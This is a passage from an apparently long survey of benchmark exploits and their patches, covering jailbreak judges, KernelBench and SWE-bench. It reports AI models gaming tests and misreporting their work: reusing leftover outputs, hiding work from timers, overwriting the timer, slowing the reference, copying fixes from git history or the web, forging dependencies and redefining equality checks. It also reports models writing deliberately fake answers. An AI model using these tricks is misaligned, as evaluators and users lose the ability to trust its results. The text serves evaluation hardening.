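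With this result, jailbreak scoring meets the definition of a patch cycle. The search for refusal phrases counted empty answers as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT revised the scoring to address this, but it counted convincing false answers as successes. The second exploit closely resembles the first, since both kinds of answer appear to comply without helping the attacker.

Models may also produce such fakes without being told to. In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told models that they had to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness when answering a harmful request. Many gave up honesty and wrote a fake answer, although models from the same family often behaved differently. Because the experiment forced a choice, it doesn't show how often models fake answers in ordinary jailbreak tests.

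Developers can also train the behaviour on purpose. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer useless answers when their safeguards fail. In their example, a request for help with hate mail gets a cheerful reply that recommends invisible stamps and whispering to a paper aeroplane. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier and two other judges classified the reply as harmful, but people did not. The researchers released 5,000 such answers, and current judges wrongly flag most of them. StrongREJECT was designed to catch nonsense like this, if not subtler falsehoods, but it does not do so reliably.

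These fakes make a model look less safe than it is, but they can help a developer by misleading attackers. An automated attack that uses a judge to decide when it has succeeded may stop at a fake and report a success. The attacker has then exploited the judge unintentionally, by falling for the developer's deliberate trap. Judges can also be deceived in the other direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that harmless framing around unchanged harmful text often led general-purpose judges to pass it as safe.

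To detect the fakes, Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes reliably separated dishonest answers from honest ones. Outside evaluators usually cannot use probes on companies' closed models because they lack access to the activations.

Newer judges still work from the text. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge of the same name that extracts the parts of an answer relevant to the request and then judges only those. The paper reports 97.3% accuracy on 330 answers without explicit refusals. Mu later ran the judge on the same answers with a different underlying model, and it did worse than StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. The human labels for these answers record whether each one is complete, clear and on topic, but not whether it is correct, so even a perfect score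 would not show that a judge can recognise a convincing but incorrect answer.

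## KernelBench: tests for fast GPU code

A jailbreak judge that only reads text cannot tell whether the instructions in an answer would work. Programs are easier to check, because a verifier can run them. KernelBench, a benchmark Stanford researchers released in February 2025, runs each program to check whether its output is correct and to measure how long it takes. Language models have exploited both checks, and several groups have published the exploits they saw along with their patches.

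### The task and the two checks

A *kernel* is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), using many threads in parallel. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in AI models, so faster kernels make models faster and cheaper to run. Few people can write good ones, and many of those who do use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (such as multiplying two matrices), 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for AI code that already contains well-tuned kernels. The model has to write a kernel that produces the same output in less time.

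The correctness check runs both programs on random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because GPUs round numbers, so two correct programs may differ in the last digits. The time check then computes

speedup = reference time / kernel time

A kernel that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the benchmark, language models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

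The correctness check covers only a small sample of cases. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered the usual five random inputs too few and used 1,000. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) adds that the benchmark fixes the input size, number format and tolerance for each task, so a kernel that fails at all other sizes can still pass.

On some tasks, the correct output hardly depended on the input. One type of task took the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of n numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The average share is always 1/n, so a program can return that constant without doing the calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks for this and similar faults when it used the benchmark. The maintainers describe their own repairs in *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 update from the Scaling Intelligence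 Lab. They also enlarged many tasks that had finished in microseconds, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the calculation time.

### Leftover answers

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write kernels, test them and build new attempts from the fastest ones. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted a claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

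Outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speedups. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged in a correction that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain one such exploit in *Kevin*. KernelBench ran the reference program first and the new kernel immediately afterwards. The reference left its output in the GPU's memory, and the new kernel could receive the same block of memory for its own output. A kernel that did nothing would then appear to have produced the correct answer, because the check compared the two outputs without establishing that the kernel had written its own. Baronio and colleagues patched this by running the new kernel first, before the reference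 had put any answer in memory.

The company Wafer found a bad kernel that the set of published defences it was using had missed. The kernel requested more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available and read whatever stray data happened to be at the addresses beyond the limit. Wafer added a check that runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and rejects it if even one bit of the output changes. This may also reject some legitimate kernels, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change how the sum is rounded.

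Researchers continued to use Sakana's archive, but they had to screen its kernels first. For a comparison on 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task and reviewed its code. If the kernel exploited the benchmark or only called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Sakana's own follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduces a stricter set of tests.

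### Calling the library

Baronio and colleagues used KernelBench to train a model called Kevin by reinforcement learning. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A model that copied the PyTorch reference would get the right answer with a speedup of 1, and so earn a reward of 1.3 without writing a kernel.

In early experiments, a small model with 7 billion parameters often passed off the reference as its own work. It did this in three ways, and the researchers wrote a rule against each.

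| What the model did | What now earns zero reward |
| --- | --- |
| Copied the PyTorch code | any use of PyTorch's neural-network functions |
| Wrote a broken kernel, with PyTorch as a fallback if it failed | the words "try" or "except", which set up a fallback |
| Wrote a kernel, then defined the final program as a copy of the reference | the word "pass", which left that definition otherwise empty |

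The training method made the problem worse. For each task, the model wrote 16 kernels, and the method scored each by how many standard deviations its reward was from the group's average. If 15 kernels fail and the sixteenth copies the reference, the copy's reward is about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight kernels succeed honestly with equal rewards and the other eight fail, each success is only 1 standard deviation above average. An exploit therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on the tasks that the model cannot yet do honestly.

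For this reason, Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters. It found a subtler version of the exploit. On tasks that combined several operations, it wrote real kernels for the easy ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. The final model solved 82% of the test tasks, up from 56% before training. Its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting the best result from 16 series of eight attempts at each task.

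Calling the library is a mild exploit because the program gives the correct answer in the measured time and breaks only the requirement that the model write the kernel itself. The rules against it are rather literal, so a model could inherit the reference program without using the word "pass", for example by putting a comment string in the empty definition. In January 2026 the maintainers drew on Kevin's rules for their own checker. It matches text patterns, and more reliable methods are planned, according to GitHub's *Static Kernel Code Checker* page.

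### Work outside the clock

GPUs take their work from queues called streams. KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the main stream, so it didn't time work that a kernel had moved to another stream. When Li and colleagues trained a model with speedup as the reward, 82 of its 250 kernels exploited this gap. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. The patched test waits for all the kernel's streams to finish before stopping the clock.

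GitHub users then found another exploit, in which the kernel returned a placeholder instead of a result. The placeholder did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the clock had stopped. Waiting for other streams to finish could not catch this, because no stream had any work yet. Li and colleagues added a check that the output was an ordinary block of numbers stored in the GPU's memory before the clock stopped.

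This counts as a patch cycle because the second exploit beats the patch for the first. But the placeholder would also have worked against the original clock, so the patch left an existing exploit open rather than creating a new one, as with the null model on AlpacaEval.

Other kernels did their work before the clock started. Some saved a result and returned it whenever a new input occupied the same memory address. This should have failed the correctness check, because the new input held different numbers, but the outputs were occasionally close enough to fall within its tolerance. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* gives a first-hand account of a related exploit in a GPU contest. An entry briefly led with a time of 1.2 milliseconds on a standard matrix calculation by reusing work from before the timed run.

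Li and colleagues also saw the model shrink the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data than the task specified. They eventually added a defence that did not depend on a particular exploit. When a reward jumped, a second language model inspected the code, with the three most similar known exploits as examples. They reported an average speedup of 3.12 after these changes. The median was 1.42, so a minority of large speedups raised the average.

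### The timer and the reference

A kernel can also falsify the measurement of its speed without changing the computation. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit reported in 2025. KernelBench's timer was an ordinary Python function, so the submitted program could replace it with one that always returned zero, making every kernel appear to take no time. Evaluators can verify that the program has not replaced the timer, or run the timer in a separate process that the program cannot change.

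Even when the clock is protected, a model can inflate its kernel's measured speedup by slowing down the reference program. Zhong and colleagues told a language model to cheat on a pooling task and let it read the verifier's source code. The model found the reference program in memory and made it do extra matrix multiplications before each timed run. The reported speedup was 93,862x, even though the clock worked correctly and the model's own kernel was no faster. Running the reference in a separate process blocks this exploit. The researchers' automated method for finding and patching such faults cut the success rate of publicly reported KernelBench exploits from 62% to 0%.

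The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, had already written in its 2025 update, "Even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge, often even harder to detect." It recommended that people inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand, even after all automated checks.

The exploits left after a patch are not always easy ones. Anyone who opens the file can see copied PyTorch code, but recognizing a misplaced stream or a slowed reference takes some knowledge of how the benchmark measures time. Exploits may also become harder for attackers to find. In 49 attempts on the pooling task without access to the source code, the attacking model never tried slowing the reference.

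The exploits do not get steadily harder, however. Replacing the timer with a constant is very simple, and it still worked after people had patched more technical exploits. The dates also show when someone published each exploit, which may be long after a model first used it.

### A limit set by the hardware

Each patch so far blocks a particular way of getting a false result. Another approach is to calculate the shortest time in which the GPU could do the work and investigate any result that is faster.

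The Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example with two matrices of 4096 × 4096 numbers, each number stored in 16 bits. The GPU is an H100, one of Nvidia's chips for data centres. With the standard method, each entry of the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is

2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

At its peak, the H100 performs about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 137 billion / 990 trillion seconds, or about 0.138 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read both matrices and write the result, about 96 megabytes in total. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. Arithmetic and memory transfers can overlap, so the minimum time is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to be faster, either it did not do the whole multiplication or the measured time is wrong.

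An evaluator can apply this test without knowing how a kernel falsified its time. It catches only results that are impossibly fast, though.

| Exploit | Does the hardware limit catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| Calling the library | No, because the measured time is real |
| Returning a leftover answer | Usually, if the kernel does almost no work |
| Using another stream, a placeholder or a saved result | Only if enough of the work is missing from the measured time |
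| Replacing the timer | Only if the false time is below the limit |
| Slowing the reference | No, because the kernel's own time is real |

Suppose PyTorch takes 0.20 milliseconds on this multiplication. A false timer that reports zero fails the test, but one that reports 0.15 milliseconds passes with an apparent speedup of 1.33. The limit therefore catches large false speedups more reliably than small ones. It also allows larger false speedups on tasks where PyTorch is much slower than the limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL-ExecBench* that a kernel could be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware limit.

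The test can also raise false alarms. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The reference does a full matrix multiplication, but Li and colleagues' model learned to multiply each row by the matching diagonal entry, which made the program 64 times faster without cheating. For 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100, the minimum runtime based on the reference's arithmetic would be 0.138 milliseconds. The shortcut is limited mainly by memory and could take as little as 0.02 milliseconds, so the test could wrongly flag it.

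A rougher rule in the maintainers' GitHub notes has the same weakness. It treats any speedup above 2x as highly unlikely, because engineers have already tuned the existing software well. A speedup that large justifies inspecting the code, but not automatically rejecting the kernel.

### A newer benchmark

Lin and colleagues, a team at Nvidia, built the hardware limit into the score itself. Their benchmark has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. Let T be the kernel's time, L the hardware limit and B the time of a strong existing kernel. The score is

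score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that only matches the existing one's speed scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit L is 50 and the existing kernel's time B is 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50), or about 0.67. A time below the limit triggers an inspection of both the kernel and the calculated limit, because either could be wrong. Slowing the reference no longer raises the score, because the evaluators measured B beforehand and it stays fixed.

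Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on all the tasks to produce strong kernels for comparison. The evaluation rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) as exploits.

| Type of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to untimed streams | 100 | 2.5% |
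| Returning saved results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest category is also the most debatable, because many real AI systems use low precision for speed, and the benchmark sometimes allows it if the result is accurate enough. Without this category, the share falls to about 8%, though any exploits the checks missed would raise it.

The agents had moved beyond the simplest forms of these exploits. One submission used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. The first pass did the calculation and stored the correct output, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. Other submissions hid precompiled machine code in a text string, so a reviewer reading the source could not see what it did. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, still relies on policy and manual review to deal with such code.

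The defences also restrict honest programmers. Lin and colleagues banned multiple streams, although some legitimate kernels use them to run faster. They shift the memory addresses before each timed run so that a kernel cannot use an address to look up a saved result. A language model reads every submission before the code runs, and a person reviews any kernel that might become the new standard of comparison, because new exploits still appear occasionally.

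Competitions provide some evidence that layered defences work against people and agents who keep trying to cheat. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combined hardware limits, fixed rules and a language model that inspects suspicious code (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). When the model flagged a new exploit with high confidence, the organisers turned the finding into an automatic rule that took little compute to run. Across three contests, the share of submissions that used exploits fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). Undetected exploits, or other changes as the contests went on, could explain some of the drop.

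### Testing inside whole applications

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how a new kernel affects the complete application that uses it. Its 31 tasks come from changes that programmers had made to widely used AI software. Each new kernel replaces the existing one in the application. The verifier first tests the kernel alone, then checks whether the AI model still answers accurately and how long the whole application takes to run.

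This makes several earlier exploits much less useful. The application still has to wait for work that was moved to another stream or postponed with a placeholder before it can use the result. A saved answer is of little use when the next input is different. The speed of a separate reference program no longer matters, because the application does not run one while it is being timed.

The wider test can miss errors too, because a kernel that is wrong only on rare inputs may not change the model's accuracy on common tasks. It also measures one kernel's speed imprecisely. If a kernel takes up 5% of an application's running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the application by only about 2.6%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

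Language models did poorly on these tasks. They completed 18.71% on average and preserved the AI model's accuracy in 47.65% of cases. The applications ran at about their original speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) also found limited gains on single kernels. Models could beat ordinary PyTorch by combining operations that spend most of their time moving data, but they rarely beat its optimising compiler on operations limited by arithmetic.

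## SWE-bench: tests for software repairs

KernelBench can compare a kernel with a reference program on as many random inputs as evaluators like. For repairs to ordinary software, evaluators usually have only a fixed set of tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular repair. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark released in 2023, relies on such tests.

Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and a *repository*, the project's code from before the request was resolved. After the agent edits the code, a verifier runs two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the request is resolved. The second set already passes and is run again to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The *reference fix* is the solution that the project's own programmers adopted.

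### Four versions

The original benchmark had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *UTBoost* (2025). Many were unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists vague task descriptions, tests that rejected correct solutions, and tests that failed because of the computer they ran on. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

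Leading models soon scored highly on Verified too. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a successor with harder, more varied tasks and code that models had not seen. In October 2026 Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version, which Dan, Da and colleagues describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main purpose of the revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
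| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | – |
| Verified | August 2024 | 500 | remove unclear tasks and unfair tests |
| Pro | September 2025 | 731 (public) | harder tasks, unfamiliar code |
| Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | repair faulty tasks, block exploits |

A patch cycle developed within the versions of SWE-bench, as evaluators tried to keep agents from finding the answers. The sequence of versions is not itself a patch cycle, because Verified and Pro were not responses to exploits.

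### Fixes left in the repository

Programmers record a project's history with a tool called Git, which stores each change as a *commit*. SWE-bench is supposed to show the agent the project as it was before the fix, but in 2025 GitHub users reported that the benchmark's ready-made environments for agents still contained later commits. An agent could list them with one command and print the reference fix with another.

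The developers removed the later commits from their images, but similar leaks remained in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version covering other programming languages, the clean-up code worked only on Python projects and left the commit history of the others intact. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points. SWE-Bench Pro also still contained later commits. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, while several other models' scores barely changed.

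Training can teach a model to look for these commits. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Qwen3-32B, an open model, learned to do this during reinforcement learning in images that still contained the fixes.

### Fixes on the web

Even with the history removed, agents with internet access can look up the fix on GitHub. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a 2026 audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. Cursor had a language model read records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without telling it which attempts had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the repository's history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

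Cursor then closed both sources by replacing each repository's history with a single commit and blocking internet access except to sites that supply software packages.

| Model | Pro score, open access | Pro score, restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

If 63% of Opus's successes used a retrieved fix, those successes contributed about 55 points to its score, yet the score fell by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Most of its original score was therefore unearned, because retrieving a fix does not demonstrate the ability to write one, but the score overstated that ability by much less than 55 points.

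Cursor has a commercial interest here because its products compete with Anthropic's and the article recommends Cursor's own private benchmark. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on Pro. Scale AI found something similar while preparing Pro V2. A frontier model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and only 237 of those successes remained after the evaluators blocked the site.

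The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Cursor saw more attempts to find answers when its prompt told the model to work without stopping. It also measured a fall of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 on Pro, while the other study found a fall of almost 7 points from removing the history alone.

### Closing one source after another

Cursor's audit does not show that sealing the commit history drives agents to the web, because its original images still contained later commits. Pro V2 provides a cleaner test because Dan and colleagues removed the fixing commits from its images before running Claude Opus 5 with internet access. The model contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. This completes a patch cycle, since agents could get around the sealed history by downloading another copy of the project.

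The next patch cut off all internet access except the connection to the model. Programs written in the language Go depend on packages called modules, and some agents that could not download these modules edited the stored copies or supplied invented versions. The forged files were not part of the code change that the agent submitted, but the tests passed because the verifier ran in the same environment the agent had used.

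That arrangement allowed an even simpler exploit. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that left the project's code alone, replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and received full marks. Their patch saves the agent's code change, applies it to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. This blocks every exploit that relies on altering something outside the submitted change, including undiscovered ones. Detecting a forgery inside the change, such as an imitation of a missing library, still requires a separate check.

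Evaluators can also close one route to an answer and miss another. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) sealed the Git history of one Pro task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new attempts found it. Repeating the old exploit could not have revealed that copy. After they removed it, none of the next attempts reached the protected material, though the trial was small and used two models.

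Newer models do not always cheat more. Among tasks that all the compared models had passed, Luo and colleagues counted those on which they could confirm deliberate exploitation. On Pro, the share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers do not attribute the lower shares to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet may have differed between runs. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those.

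None of these measures can remove an answer that a model memorised during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some Verified tasks or their fixes. In one case the tests required a parameter name that the task never mentioned, but GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

### Tests that accept wrong changes

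An agent without access to the answer can still pass with a wrong change if the tests are weak. The programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to catch every mistake someone else might make.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests on Verified allow this. Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It was told to write up to three changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and it succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). One change forwarded security settings only for the exact file names in the test. Another checked whether particular test functions were running and behaved differently if they were.

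A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the same tasks over three runs. The tests were identical, so the percentage of a benchmark reported as exploitable means little unless the attacker is also named.

These figures exclude passing changes that match the reference fix, because an attacker told to write a wrong change may accidentally write a correct one, especially when the real fix is only a line or two. Sonnet 4 initially appeared to exploit 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing changes were the reference fix, apart from trivial rewording. When Rajan hid the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's passing "exploits" matched that fix.

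Rajan therefore compared the text of each passing change with the reference fix, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another language model. A change counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. The last column below includes only changes that behaved differently on a case described in the bug report.

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a reported case |
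| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The looser count may include legitimate fixes, because two correct programs can behave differently where the issue report leaves a choice open. A person read Sonnet 4's passing changes and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's passing changes, so the 57.8% figure is less certain. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, but even the strictest figures are well above zero.

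### Wrong changes in ordinary attempts

An attack shows what a benchmark's tests would accept, but not what agents submit. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts by agents on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the agent's change seemed to violate. Each new test had to fail on that change and pass on the reference fix. A second model then judged whether the task required what the test checked.

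By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on Verified, 29.2% on the original Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak tests. Almost two thirds of the attempts came from DeepSWE, so it has the most influence on the overall rate.

The errors included both oversights and exploits. One DeepSWE task required a compressed file to be smaller than another file, but the tests compared only their lengths. An agent truncated its file to one byte shorter than the other, and the corrupt file passed.

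On DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong changes among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%), a much lower rate than TestJack's. Rajan's stricter standard of proof probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies also used different attempts. In Rajan's sample, 542 changes (40%) differed from the reference fix on a stated requirement, close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12, which Rajan describes as a minimum, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Language models made the final judgements in both studies, so neither figure establishes how many passing changes a competent programmer would reject.

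Programmers who maintain a project may apply an even higher standard. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review changes that had passed Verified's tests and reports that they would not have accepted many of the changes.

### Tests that reject correct changes

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite fault: tests that could reject correct solutions. For Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

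In one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the reference fix but not in the task description. A correct solution with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked anything. In another task, the reference fix dealt with three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

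The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and OpenAI did not audit the others. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro, but soon withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. By then, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Most of the faults were overly strict tests or poor instructions, but human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

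These studies found different faults partly because they used different methods. Auditing the tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. It reveals little about tests that accept wrong work, because a model is unlikely to fail a task with very weak tests. Yao and colleagues examined only successful attempts, so their study could reveal little about tests that reject correct work. A benchmark can have both problems, and its average score may look reasonable if they partly cancel out.

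### Why stricter tests can make things worse

A change must pass every test, so adding a test can only turn passes into failures. The new test may reject a wrong change that previously passed, but it may also reject a correct one, and any correct change that the existing tests reject will still fail. Removing a test can only turn failures into passes.

Suppose a user asks for a website to refuse empty usernames, but the existing tests don't cover this case. An agent can pass them without changing anything, so an evaluator adds a test that checks whether the site refuses an empty username. An agent that does nothing now fails. But if the new test also requires the exact error message from the reference fix, it rejects every correct solution that words the message differently.

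Running the new test on the reference fix does not expose this problem, because the reference fix contains the expected message. The check does catch tests that are simply wrong, which language models often write. But the reference fix also reflects many choices that the task does not require, and a test that depends on one of them still passes the check. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening SWE-bench's tests, therefore tries to keep its new tests independent of the details of the reference fix. TestJack derives its tests from the task description for the same reason.

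Even tests written this way can be too strict. To save money, Yao and colleagues examined a few attempts at each task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks these tests rejected 1,863 attempts, but the full individual audit rejected only about half of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which leave it unclear whether a solution needs the behaviour being tested.

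Evaluators can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the instructions. If a test expects a particular error message, they can tell the agent to use it, which makes the test fair without weakening it. This works less well when the test depends on how the reference fix is written, because complete instructions would reveal the solution.

### Attacks on the repaired benchmark

Pro V2 relied heavily on clearer instructions. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults. When one of them rewrote an instruction to fix a fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix had to solve the new version and pass the hidden tests. The project repaired 391 of Pro's 731 tasks and discarded 89.

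| Fault | Likely effect | Repaired | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty grading program or environment | rejects correct work | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | rejects correct work | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | rejects correct work | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the task | accepts wrong work | 1 | 33 |
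| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

About nine in ten repairs fixed faults that had caused correct work to be rejected. The engineers added a single check to one task with weak tests and discarded the other weakly tested tasks they had identified. Scores on the new version are very high, with Claude Opus 5 solving 99.4% of the tasks.

Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks with Sonnet 5.5. The model had one attempt at each task with the same information as an ordinary agent, and another after reading the tests. On 23 tasks, it produced a wrong change that passed. One task required a program that rewrites search queries, and the model supplied a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another required a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, and the model's version blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a change passed but Rajan's checks could not establish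 whether it was wrong, so the true number may be higher.

A model that can solve a task has no need to cheat on it, so the 23% does not mean that 23% of Opus 5's solutions are wrong. It also does not show that stronger tests fail, because hardly any of these tasks had received them. The history of weak tests therefore includes no revision that an exploit later beat, so one part of a patch cycle is missing.

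Dan and colleagues used three automated audits to find faulty tasks that the review had missed. The first, which covered reward hacking among other problems, flagged 387 tasks for engineers to revise. In one of the later audits, a language model compared the instructions, tests and reference fix without running any code. In the other, models attempted every task and a judge looked for the causes of their failures. Neither tried to get an incorrect code change past the tests.

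## Rewards in the training of coding models

Weak tests in a benchmark inflate some models' scores but don't change the models. When developers use the same tests to reward a model during training, each wrong program that passes makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The model can then write such programs on other tasks too, including some with sound tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes reasoning models that subverted the tests in coding tasks. The exploits spread during a training run until OpenAI fixed the environments (the tasks and their files, tools and verifiers). The underlying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that a second language model could detect o3-mini's exploits by reading its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought worked far better than reading only actions and outputs, even when the second model was GPT-4o,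 which is weaker than o3-mini.

### How often models cheat after training

Outside evaluators usually see a model only after training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 redefined the equality check so that the grader treated any answer as correct.

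On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have led the model to try. The tasks may also have been harder than those in HCAST. The evaluators also searched the two sets differently. They read every RE-Bench run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, but only the HCAST runs that another language model had flagged. They warn that they may have missed cases.

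These scores were not rewards, because o3 was no longer in training. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned from similar tasks during training. Misunderstanding does not explain all of the cheating, because o3 answered "no" all ten times the evaluators asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intention. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect.

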